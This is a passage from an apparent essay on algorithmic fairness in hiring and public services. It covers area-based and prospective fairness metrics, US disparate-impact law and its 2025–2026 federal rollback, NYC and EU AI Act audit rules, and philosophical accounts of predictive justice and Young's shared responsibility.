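Tang and colleagues support their position with two real datasets. The first combines 2023 census records from California with the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks neighbourhoods by socio-economic disadvantage. Black women in more deprived areas tended to have lower incomes. This shows that race and sex together do not capture everyone's situation. But it is weak evidence that the areas caused the difference, because people with little money move to cheaper places and the index includes residents' incomes.

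The second comes from OSF HealthCare, a US hospital network, and covers about 45,000 patients between 2012 and 2022. Among white women, the average age at first breast screening was more than three years higher in the most deprived areas than in the least deprived. The network used the same screening guideline everywhere, so different official advice does not explain the gap. Poor transport or less access to care might explain it, but the records do not show which does.

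The researchers then simulated 10,000 new screenings in the poor region. Of these, 1,367 led to early detection with that region's usual ages at first screening, compared with 1,461 with the rich region's younger ages, an increase of about 7%. The simulation counts a detection as early if a woman's first screening comes no later than the onset of cancer, and assumes that she attends regularly afterwards. Screening people younger was therefore bound to help, and the result only roughly estimates how much.

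For auditors, the most practical proposal is Social Determinant Parity, which compares outcomes across areas as demographic parity compares them across groups. Suppose a lender approves 75% of applicants from prosperous areas and 45% from deprived ones, and that Black and white applicants are each split evenly between the two kinds of area. The lender then approves 60% of both racial groups, so demographic parity is satisfied even though the approval rate in deprived areas is only 0.6 times the rate in prosperous ones.

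An auditor could calculate this from one lender's decisions and a list of postcodes, so it still tests a single decision, with the applicants grouped differently. Critics could object that area is then just another sensitive attribute. Tang and colleagues reply that the purpose is to find conditions that someone can change. The calculation does treat area like any other sensitive attribute, but the reply is somewhat persuasive because a city can improve a bus service but cannot change anyone's race.

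For the same reason, the researchers reject the idea that estimating the causal effect of race already accounts for neighbourhood effects. A city cannot learn from such an estimate what better schools would achieve. That is hard to work out because raising one resident's income also changes the neighbourhood for everyone else, while standard causal methods rely on the assumption that helping one person leaves other people's outcomes unchanged.

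### Asking who bears the mistakes

Another proposal, from Hertweck, Heitz and Loi's *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), keeps the existing group fairness metrics but does not treat them as definitions of justice. It starts with a theory of what each individual should receive, such as equal benefits for everyone, enough for everyone, or as much as possible for whoever has least. No real system fully achieves its ideal. Under this proposal, an auditor should therefore check how close the system comes for individuals, then use group fairness metrics to check whether the shortfalls fall more heavily on some groups.

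In one of their examples, ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, but only forty units exist. Giving everyone four units would kill all ten, while giving five units to eight people would save eight. Suppose a hospital faces this choice a hundred times and always saves eight. Each time, it comes as close as it can to giving everyone enough, but 200 people die in total. If 150 of them belong to a group that makes up half the patients, the hospital has to explain the disparity.

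Hertweck and colleagues strongly agree with Kasirzadeh's criticism that fairness metrics leave out power and social dynamics, and they urge practitioners not to treat a satisfied criterion as proof of justice. They use "structural injustice" much more narrowly than Young does, only for unevenly distributed deviations that show up in a system's own data. They also set aside questions about fair procedures.

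The approach requires an institution to state its ideal, but the institution can choose a convenient one. If a court's ideal is to detain exactly the people who would reoffend, Green's perfect predictor achieves it, and the proposal requires no further test, even though the court detains half of one group. The same predictor might fall short of an ideal that also covered people's freedom or later employment. Some ideals also require more information than others. An auditor can see from the actual results whether everyone has enough, but judging whether the worst-off have as much as possible requires knowing what else the institution could have done.

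### Judging a model by its effect on unemployment

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, propose judging a model by how introducing it would change the distribution of goods such as work. Under this approach, which they call prospective fairness, an evaluator chooses a measure of inequality and compares its present value with its likely value after the model is in use.

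Zezulka and Genin examine public employment services, which in several countries predict who will remain unemployed for a long time. An office might use the same prediction to offer training to the people at highest risk or to withhold it from them as hopeless. The Flemish service has used its scores to contact people at higher risk first. The Austrian service planned to concentrate support on people with middling prospects and offer little to those with very good or very bad ones. Someone mistakenly given a high risk score could gain a training place under a policy that favors people at high risk but lose one under the Austrian plan, so Zezulka and Genin doubt that anyone can call the prediction fair without knowing the policy.

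A successful programme can also make the model it relies on fail a fairness test. Sufficiency requires a given score to mean the same risk for women and men. Suppose a score means a 60% risk of long-term unemployment for both. If training then reduces the risk to 40% for women and 50% for men with that score, the model no longer satisfies sufficiency, and an auditor would record a violation even though the training helped both groups.

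Zezulka and Genin tested policies on Swiss administrative data from 2003, covering about 100,000 registered unemployed people aged 24 to 55 and six types of labour market programme. In these data, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed. Their simulations had three main results:

- Requiring the risk predictions to satisfy demographic parity or the equal opportunity criterion made targeting less effective. It undermined efforts both to reduce long-term unemployment and to narrow the gap between women and men.
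- Withholding programmes from the people at highest risk was no more efficient than giving them priority.
- Predicting how much each person would benefit from a programme worked better than predicting risk, and produced a more equal distribution of work.

Demographic parity can deny help to people who need it. Suppose a perfect model offers help to everyone who would otherwise stay unemployed in a group of 1,000 women and 1,000 men with the Swiss rates. It would select 436 women and 397 men. For the same total, demographic parity would require about 417 of each, so about 20 women who need help would lose it to men who do not.

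These results come from simulating policies with one country's records, not from trying them in practice. To estimate how a programme would affect someone who never attended it, researchers have to assume that the records include everything that influenced both attendance and finding work. If motivated people were more likely to choose training, for example, and the records don't capture motivation, the training may look more effective than it is. The estimates may also be wrong when many more people take part. Programmes of this kind do not create jobs, as Zezulka and Genin note, so some trainees will get jobs that other unemployed people would have filled.

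An assessment also depends on which inequality it measures. The gap between women and men was 3.9 percentage points, while the gap between Swiss citizens and non-citizens was 15.8. A policy could narrow the gender gap while widening the citizenship gap, so an assessor who reported only one might miss the larger problem.

### What an auditor needs to know

Each approach requires information that an ordinary audit of a single model does not. The table's last row refers to the method for separating direct discrimination from inherited disadvantage.

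| What the auditor measures | What the auditor needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes by area | Addresses linked to data about places | A gap does not reveal its cause, and area averages hide differences between neighbours |
| Shortfalls from an ideal, by group | A chosen ideal and the benefit or harm to each person | A narrow ideal can approve an unjust institution |
| Change in an inequality after a model is introduced | A chosen good, records of past outcomes and causal assumptions | Effects may differ in a new job market or at a larger scale |
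| Direct and inherited parts of a gap | Information about earlier stages and a starting point | The split changes with the starting point and the method |

A full assessment for the loan applicant in the first section would require joining the records of her school, bank and employer. None of the three could do this alone, and many people would object to a government agency doing it. Tang and colleagues suggest keeping exact addresses in a restricted store and giving developers only derived measures, such as a deprivation score. This would protect privacy better, but it would not link the decisions one person has faced. An auditor would need the legal power to link those decisions.

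### Why US law examines one employer and one job

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against job discrimination. Under the disparate impact provisions Congress added in 1991, an applicant has to show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

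Courts and regulators look at one employer at a time because they have to decide who must change a practice or pay compensation, and a combined figure for fifty companies would not identify the one responsible. They look at one job at a time because selection rates mean little unless the applicants are competing for the same job. As the pymetrics data showed, pooling many positions can hide disparities in some of them.

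The Supreme Court narrowed the focus further in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a case about promotions in a state agency. About 54% of Black candidates passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white candidates, and argued that the final result was fair. The Court rejected this defence because the law protects individuals, and the people who failed the test had already lost their chance at promotion. If courts considered only the end of the process, those people would have had no claim.

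Disparate-impact law can address some earlier injustice when a job requirement is unrelated to the work, as in *Griggs*. Burrows describes a more recent case, in which the EEOC secured relief in 2021 for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. But if an unjust school leaves someone without a skill that the job requires, an employer may lawfully reject her for lacking it.

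Software vendors, as well as employers, may be liable for discrimination in hiring. In 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, who said he had been turned down for more than a hundred jobs, pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose screening software the employers used. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, a court could examine how one vendor's software affects applicants across many employers, though only for discrimination that the law already prohibits.

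### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates hiring software more directly. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each rate by the highest. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Checking combinations catches gaps that separate checks miss, but it makes each group smaller. Ferrara shows that a fixed threshold can raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and identify where there is too little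 data to judge.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although the figure may help someone bring a claim under another law. The audit does not test whether the tool predicts good work, and it does not cover age or disability. The city's rules also let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling can hide gaps, as it did with pymetrics, and the calculation does not track applicants from one employer to the next.

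### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since April 2025, the US government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed that month, set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the order directs all federal agencies to give these cases low priority.

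On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. In the department's view, employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. It also holds that people who bring a claim must show that one specific practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, also calls the EEOC's current rules on validation studies unlawful. Employers use these studies to show that a test predicts performance.

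Burrows argues that the opinion misdescribes the law, which forbids only unjustified disparities and protects people of every race. The disagreement matters for hiring software because rejected applicants seldom see the model that scored them, so they can hardly prove that another model would be equally accurate and less harmful. The vendor is much better placed to look for one.

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Title VII is unchanged, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private claims and state-law claims survive. The opinion's immediate effect is to make a federal agency less likely to investigate or sue on applicants' behalf.

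Other agencies have taken similar steps at different points on the pathway. In July 2026 the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, also gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) describes that guidance as best practices for employers.

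The government may also collect less information. In July 2026, the EEOC proposed ending the EEO-1 to EEO-6 workforce reports, in which employers, unions and schools give figures on race and sex (EEOC, 2026). These reports count people in jobs, not rejected applicants, so they cannot reveal systemic rejection. But they let an agency compare many employers, and replacing them would take years.

The federal government has also been moving to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The federal agenda projected that the rescission would take effect in January 2027, but the National Law Review reported that no final rule had yet been issued. It also quoted the EEOC as saying that the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. Even after a rescission, auditors could keep using the four-fifths calculation, and courts would still have to apply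 Title VII.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates how a system is developed and used instead of setting a permitted gap between groups. It classifies many systems for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk. A tool that only performs a narrow procedural task may be exempt, unless it profiles applicants.

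Developers of high-risk hiring systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Employers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell workers or applicants that it is being used. The Act does not require any particular fairness criterion, such as separation or sufficiency.

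Parts of the Act apply to more than a single prediction. If a system continues to learn after its release, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. Monitoring after release must also, where relevant, cover interactions with other AI systems. A regulator could use these provisions to ask about feedback or about several tools rejecting the same people, but the provisions do not clearly require anyone to count systemic rejections. EU discrimination law may go further. Zezulka and Genin cite legal research suggesting that whether an algorithm worsens an existing inequality is becoming a central test of compliance.

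The EU AI Act's main duties for hiring systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU (2026) adopted amendments on 29 June that postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for employment systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could help auditors who cannot compare groups because nobody recorded who belongs to which group.

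### Harms that fall between the rules

None of these rules directly covers a disparity that builds up across organisations. A disparate-impact claim can challenge one organisation at a time, but no regulator has to measure the combined effect. The rules also don't require an employer to make up for unjust schooling when its entrance test accurately measures a necessary skill. If every employer rejects applicants with an employment gap, those who took time off to recover from an illness may have a claim under disability law, but others may not.

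In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain and colleagues propose that regulators look for patterns of rejection across a whole job sector, because no employer can see its competitors' decisions. They want the EEOC to collect information about which candidates employers reject, how often the same people are rejected, and how far algorithms are responsible. These audits could reveal overlooked groups, such as people with employment gaps. Employers could then let applicants explain their circumstances, which would help some of them without setting quotas.

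They also want the FTC to consider acting when direct competitors rely on the same hiring algorithm. As a precedent, they cite lawsuits alleging that landlords used shared software from RealPage to fix rents. The FTC's retreat from disparate-impact cases does not rule out such action, since competition law is separate. But the comparison is imperfect because landlords who coordinate rents raise prices for tenants, while employers that buy the same screener may still compete for workers and set wages independently.

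Other proposals are for decision-makers themselves. Employers could try some lower-ranked candidates about whom an algorithm is uncertain, to learn whether it underrates them. They could also choose at random among candidates whom the model cannot reliably tell apart. Jain and colleagues argue that randomising in this way need not leave the employer worse off. But it would not help anyone whom the model confidently and wrongly places far below the cutoff.

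The EEOC is now less likely to take on these audits than when Jain and colleagues wrote, since it proposes to collect less data. A city or state could start with a smaller requirement, under which each large vendor would report how many people had applied to several of its clients, how many of them it had recommended to none, and how that number compared with the number expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues made this calculation from pymetrics's own records, and it does not require anyone's race or postcode. The figures would leave out applications through other vendors and, as in that study, would not show how many of the shared rejections were mistakes.

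## Whether the fairness of a single model still matters, and who answers for the rest

If a city required large vendors to report how many applicants they had recommended to none of their clients, the vendors would have to measure a problem that no single client causes. Many engineers would say that this is not their job, because they build models that predict well and elected governments decide what to do about unemployment. Some critics of algorithmic fairness argue instead that adjusting a model is wasted effort while the society around it stays unjust.

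Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, call the first group minimalists and the second maximalists. Minimalists want engineers to concentrate on a model's performance and leave its social costs to policymakers. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS came close to this, and Rawls's view that different institutions have different responsibilities partly supports it. Minimalism also discourages engineers from building their own politics into a product. But policymakers can't always repair a poor model. If a tool is worse at telling good risks from bad in one group than in another, a legislature can't fix that by changing the threshold or the penalty.

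Maximalists think that people should "build just societies, not just algorithms". Davis and Williams (2026) take this kind of position in *The Injustice of Fairness*, arguing that efforts to make algorithms fair have failed. They propose replacing fairness with repair and redress, an approach they call "algorithmic reparation". Green and Kasirzadeh partly agree, but both accept that fairness metrics are sometimes useful.

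### Predictive justice

Lazar and Stone defend a third position. They distinguish a prediction, which estimates how likely something is in a new case, from a decision, which is what someone does with the prediction. Moral rules obviously apply to decisions. Lazar and Stone argue that predictions must also meet a moral standard, which they call predictive justice. Their argument has four steps:

1. In unjust societies, the tools people use to represent the world tend to treat the experience of advantaged groups as normal, so they work worse for everyone else. Examples include sensors, censuses, medical research and computer vision.
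2. This poorer performance is partly a result of injustice, and it helps to sustain that injustice.
3. People who build models have reason to help remedy past injustice and to avoid contributing to more of it.
4. They should therefore give priority to how well their models work for disadvantaged groups.

Under the resulting principle, a model is predictively just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for systematically advantaged ones.

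Suppose a vendor's software scores recorded interviews. It recommends 90% of capable applicants with a standard accent, but only 70% of capable applicants with an accent common in poorer districts. The vendor could replace it with any of three other models.

| Share of capable applicants recommended | Standard accent | Regional accent |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 90% | 70% |
| Trained on more recordings of the regional accent | 89% | 82% |
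| Trained almost entirely on the regional accent | 75% | 83% |
| Current model, made stricter for the standard accent | 70% | 70% |

The current model fails the test because the second would gain the disadvantaged group twelve points and lose the other group only one. If these are the only options, the second model passes, because the third would gain the disadvantaged group just one more point and lose the other group fourteen. The last model fails because it helps nobody, even though it meets the equal opportunity criterion and the second does not. The principle sets no threshold for a disproportionate loss, so harder cases would still require judgement.

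How serious a failure is depends on its cause and on who is responsible for the model. Lazar and Stone see less injustice, or none, when error rates differ only because of an innocent statistical effect, such as different distributions of risk in the two groups. They judge exam-monitoring software more harshly when it works worse for darker skin, a failure that arises partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. They also expect more from a state or a large technology company than from a small contractor.

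In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that algorithmic interventions cannot fix differences in performance between groups. The principle could still hold, because the vendor in the example improves its model by collecting more recordings, which goes beyond changing the algorithm. But where there is no remedy at all, a model could satisfy the principle, and so be predictively just, yet work so badly for one group that nobody should use it on them.

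Lazar and Stone argue against judging predictions simply by the decisions they lead to. Their first objection is that this can be circular. A court may want to justify detaining someone by citing a high risk score, but if the designers chose the model because they approved of the detentions it would produce, the score cannot independently justify the detention. Lazar and Stone also worry that engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society would bypass the democratic process. Lazar and Stone instead want engineers to test a model at a range of reasonable thresholds and leave the choice of threshold to people with the authority to make it.

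Testing a model at several thresholds only partly separates predictions from decisions. It shows how the model performs under stricter and more lenient policies, but not whether the people it flags will be helped or punished. The Flemish and Austrian employment services chose opposite responses to a high risk score, so an engineer who does not know the policy cannot tell which of the model's mistakes matter most.

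### An equally accurate model with an unjust purpose

Suppose a warehouse company wants to predict which workers will try to organise a union, so that it can dismiss them before they do. Twenty local workers and twenty migrant workers would try. The vendor trained its model mostly on messages in the local language, so the model identifies sixteen of the local organisers but only ten of the migrants. Under the principle of predictive justice, the vendor should make the model more accurate for migrants. If the model then identifies sixteen migrant organisers, it will work equally well for both groups, but the company will dismiss six more migrants.

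Lazar and Stone can condemn the policy, because they accept that justice in outcomes and procedures matters more than predictive justice. They also hold that nobody has the authority to make unreasonable decisions. And their principle is only a necessary condition for a just model, so a model may satisfy it and still be one that nobody should build. But in this case the improvement itself harms the group it was supposed to benefit. It seems better to say that predictive justice gives engineers a reason to improve a model only if using the model is permissible. Someone has to judge that first, and an engineer who knows what the model is for can hardly leave the judgment entirely to the client.

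Criminal justice raises the same problem in a less extreme form. Green's perfect predictor is predictively just because nobody could improve its predictions, but the court still detains half of one group. Zhang (2022) argues in *Affirmative Algorithms* that most prominent fairness notions equalise some form of accuracy, and that equal accuracy does not ensure equal justice. Sabera objects in *Beyond “Fairness”* to predictive punishment even when the tool is fair and accurate, because such punishment infringes the right to be treated as an individual.

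Loi and colleagues raise a different objection. Under predictive justice, the same gap in performance is worse in a society with deeper background injustice. But the crime forecast and the street cameras in their example operate in the same society, and the police could adjust the forecast until its error rates matched the cameras'. The principle would then treat them alike, although the forecast still seems less fair. Lazar and Stone could accept this and say that performance is one of several moral questions about predictions. Their principle would then supplement an account of which evidence is fair to use, but could not replace it.

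### Narayanan's case against the fairness frame

Narayanan, like Selbst and colleagues, thinks it is effectively a category error to call a model fair or unfair on its own. The question of whether algorithms can be fair may be about their statistical properties, which are only loosely connected to what happens to people, or about the whole decision-making system, which nobody can assess by examining the algorithm.

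Narayanan supports this with the record of the algorithmic fairness movement, which was a little over a decade old in 2025. He finds only a few cases in which treating a problem as discrimination led to an adequate remedy. For example, Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and police in Britain changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits public scrutiny and the threat of legal action for such changes.

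Narayanan's main example of failure is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders check whether its tool predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, which analyses video interviews, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like this could still pass a bias audit if it gave men and women equal scores. Employers also use such tools mainly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres. The indignity of performing for a machine therefore falls mostly on people with lower incomes, a pattern that auditors cannot detect by testing one tool.

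Narayanan identifies three reasons why the focus on discrimination often falls short. First, a disparity is sometimes a symptom of an institution that is failing in other ways. Second, people sometimes have no way to contest a decision, as when governments use automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud. A scandal over one such system in the Netherlands led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign. Third, the disagreement is sometimes about values. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but thinks that how far a company must make up for past injustice should be decided through democratic politics, not by scholars with a preferred criterion.

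This record is better evidence that bias audits leave a lot out than that they achieve little, because a vendor that corrects a disparity before release leaves no scandal to count. The successes also suggest a modest role for judging single models. Amazon's screener was itself faulty, and the company could stop the harm by withdrawing it. In a textbook he co-wrote, Narayanan treats fairness metrics as diagnostics that can indicate when a decision-making system may be discriminatory. His view is therefore closer to Lazar and Stone's than the title of his chapter suggests, though he gives the diagnostic results much less weight than they do.

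Narayanan would rather study "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations that use both software and people to make decisions. He compares them with traditional bureaucracies at three levels, the first of which is goals. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials discover what they value by choosing between concrete policies, rather than settling their values first. A machine learning system, however, needs someone to give it an explicit goal in advance. Narayanan reports that the move to algorithms in organ transplants gave priority to goals such as saving the most lives, with little public debate about other ideas of who deserves an organ.

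The second level is policy, where the model replaces or supplements written rules. The third is how officials handle individual cases. Judges who override a risk score often do so for moral reasons that its designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In one study, 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they used information it lacked. Researchers could ask how these judges do this and whether a redesigned tool would help other judges. They could also ask whether a small gain in accuracy is worth having if it makes a model harder to explain and appeals more expensive.

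### Replies in the same volume

*Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, pairs Narayanan's chapter with one by Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. According to the editors, Mitchell considers fair algorithms a morally important aim but argues that no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". Shea (2026), in a review of the volume, quotes her view that fairness "can only be manifested within contexts". This view is also more a criticism of judging models in isolation than a defence of it. But Mitchell keeps fairness as an aim for people who build algorithms, while Narayanan wants to move the question of fairness to the organisation.

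The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more direct reply. It uses "algorithmic fairness" for debates about when it is fair, in the ordinary sense, to use machine learning in a particular way and context. This definition already covers how a model is used, so the category error is in the particular papers and audits that treat a statistical result as the whole answer.

In another chapter relevant to Narayanan's call for explanations and appeals, the philosopher Emily Sullivan warns of a "tyranny of rationalization" if institutions have to explain every AI decision. As Shea describes it, a bureaucracy could use explanatory software to justify whatever outcome it prefers. An applicant would then receive reasons but no real chance to change the result, so a right to an explanation may need to come with access to a person who can reverse the decision.

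### Whether structural critique gives practitioners anything to do

An engineer who reads Young, Hoffmann and Kasirzadeh learns that her metrics miss much injustice, but she may not learn what to do about it, since she can't build houses or reform schools. Practitioners can reasonably complain that they can at least use a flawed metric to choose a model.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that fairness metrics give less guidance than they seem to. They draw on political philosophy's distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and judge real societies by how far they fall short of it. Non-ideal theorists start with an injustice that people complain about, look for its causes and ask who can change them. They still use ideals, but as hypotheses about what might solve the problem, which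 they revise if they don't work.

Fazelpour and Lipton see fairness metrics as ideal theory on a small scale. A researcher imagines a fair state of affairs, such as equal selection rates, measures the distance from it and adjusts the model to reduce that distance. This approach can overlook injustices that the ideal leaves out. For example, a judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering the facts treats all groups equally but still wrongs many of their members.

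The approach can also treat different problems as the same. In US higher education, white students are underrepresented relative to Asian students, and Black students relative to white students. Demographic parity counts both gaps as violations. But Fazelpour and Lipton point out that the first exists despite a history of discrimination against Asian Americans, while the second results from discrimination against Black Americans. A college can't tell which gap to correct from their sizes alone.

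Ideal theory also usually assumes that nearly everyone does what justice requires, so it doesn't settle what an employer should do when the schools have failed. On this view, the impossibility result is unsurprising, because a decision-maker controls only its own predictions, and a society with many unjust institutions will contain gaps that one set of predictions cannot close.

Fazelpour and Lipton also warn that companies can cite a fairness metric as proof that their system is fair. One of their examples is pymetrics, which claimed that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of demographic parity alone. The later study of its records found adverse impact for some positions.

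Suppose a shop's hiring model predicts who will leave within six months, and marks down applicants with long commutes, most of whom live in a poorer district. The model recommends 30% of applicants from that district and 50% of the rest. Forcing both rates to 50% would get more people from the district hired, but many would still leave. An engineer might instead ask former employees why they left, and learn that the early shift starts at six and the first bus arrives at half past. If the shop moves the shift to seven, people with long commutes will have less reason to leave, and a model trained on later records should mark them down less. Elster would doubt that anyone can foresee all the effects of such a change, but the shop can check after six months whether fewer people have left.

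Fazelpour and Lipton acknowledge that the approach requires detailed knowledge of the setting and difficult value judgements, and they offer no procedure that an engineer could apply everywhere. Sahlgren later made the idea more specific by distinguishing six kinds of non-ideal work on fair machine learning. Three keep ideals but change how people specify or use them. The other three start from facts that idealised models leave out, such as other people's failure to do their part. Sahlgren argues that all six are compatible with the usual metrics, because the metrics are used for different questions. For instance, the shop could use a metric to detect the gap between districts, then interview people to find out why it exists.

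The complaint is a fair criticism of some structural writing, but not of the whole approach. An engineer also cannot fix the problem alone. She can find the pattern and report it, but only the shop can move the shift, and only the city or the bus company can change the timetable.

### From liability to social connection

Nobody in this example has done anything a court would punish. Under what Young calls the liability model, a person is responsible for a harm if their voluntary actions caused it and they have no valid excuse, such as unavoidable ignorance. Strict liability drops the requirement of fault. The shop manager could say that competitors open just as early, and the bus company could say that too few people travel before six.

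Young therefore adds a second model. Under the social connection model, everyone who contributes by their actions to processes with unjust results shares a responsibility to work to change those processes. It differs from liability in five ways:

- Finding one party responsible does not clear the others.
- Liability treats a harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state. Social connection asks whether what people regard as normal is acceptable, for example that software rejects most applicants before anyone reads their applications.
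- It looks mainly to the future, because the harm is still going on, and asks how to stop it more than whom to punish.
- Contributors share the responsibility, and each of them bears it personally.
- People can discharge it only by acting together.

Young still applies the liability model to cases that fit it. A vendor that hid the results of a failed audit would deserve blame, and so would an employer that told it to. Using software does not remove this responsibility. In a chapter that Nyholm and colleagues summarise, Fabio Tollon and Shannon Vallor argue that people can answer for what an AI system does, much as a commander answers for the actions of soldiers.

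### Four considerations in one hiring chain

Suppose forty employers buy the same résumé screener, and it marks down applicants with employment gaps. If everyone who takes part in this process is responsible, people need a way to decide what to do first. Young suggests considering how much power someone has over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act together.

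| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Controls the model and can see rejections across clients | Earns fees from every client | Weak unless clients or regulators object | Can work through industry standards bodies |
| Employer | Chooses what to screen for and who reads rejected applications | Saves recruiters' time | Some, because it loses good applicants | Can work through trade associations |
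| Regulator | Can demand data and set rules for all vendors | Gains little directly | Depends on its mandate and the government in office | Can coordinate with other agencies |
| Applicant with a gap | Has almost none | Gains nothing | Strong | Can join a union, campaign or joint lawsuit |

The vendor should probably act first. It has the most power, and it alone can easily count the people whom all its clients reject. It could also test whether employment gaps still help predict performance once the model knows an applicant's skills. Each employer can ask applicants to explain a gap and have someone read a sample of the rejected applications.

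Competition limits what either will do voluntarily. A vendor whose software passes more applicants makes more work for recruiters, so some clients may switch to a rival. Young describes the same problem in the clothing industry, where a legal minimum for wages and conditions protects decent employers from less scrupulous competitors. No company can impose such a minimum on its rivals, so that task falls to the regulator. If a government retreats from it, as the US government has with disparate impact, the others are still responsible but can achieve less.

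Under Young's model, the applicant shares responsibility without being to blame, and she has knowledge the others lack. She sees only her own rejections, but a union that collected several hundred could show that employers keep turning away people who took time off to care for a child. Applicants without employment gaps may never have asked for the screener, but they face less competition because of it, which gives them some reason to support the union's campaign.

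### Whether shared responsibility binds anyone

Critics object that when a responsibility is shared by everyone, no one in particular has to act on it. Each of the forty employers can say it is one of many, that the vendor should act first, and that it has chosen to work on some other injustice. Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, notes that Young treats the responsibility as one people have all things considered, yet leaves them discretion over it.

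Gunnemyr also argues that taking part in a structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. The hiring chain makes both claims plausible. A foundation that has never used the screener might easily be able to fund an independent study, while an applicant with no savings may be unable to do anything useful, although she takes part every time she applies. If so, much of the responsibility that Young bases on participation depends instead on the ability to help. Participation still seems to matter when two parties are equally able to help, since it is reasonable to ask an employer that uses the screener before asking one that does not.

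Part of the reply is that shared responsibility differs from collective responsibility, a distinction Young takes from the philosopher Larry May. A company can be responsible as a body without every employee being responsible, but when people share a responsibility, each of them has it. So none of the forty employers is excused because there are thirty-nine others. McKeown, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, develops Young's view into a more definite duty, arguing that everyone is an agent of justice and has a responsibility to take part in global civil society. Risse reaches a related conclusion from Rawls, who gave citizens as a body the task of keeping society's background conditions fair. Those citizens are also the individuals who go about their own business under the rules, so they cannot leave the task to somebody else.

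Discretion also has limits. People with a duty to give to charity can choose which one, but someone who never gives has failed in that duty. In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum argues that people who ignore a forward-looking responsibility eventually become guilty of having ignored it. Young was reluctant to blame people in this way, and Smyth argues that Young's model neglects the role of the emotions in moral life. Nussbaum's point applies especially well to organisations, because they keep records. A vendor that has never counted the applicants whom all its clients reject may have an excuse the first time someone asks. If it has three years of figures and has changed nothing, it is hard to see what excuse it still has.
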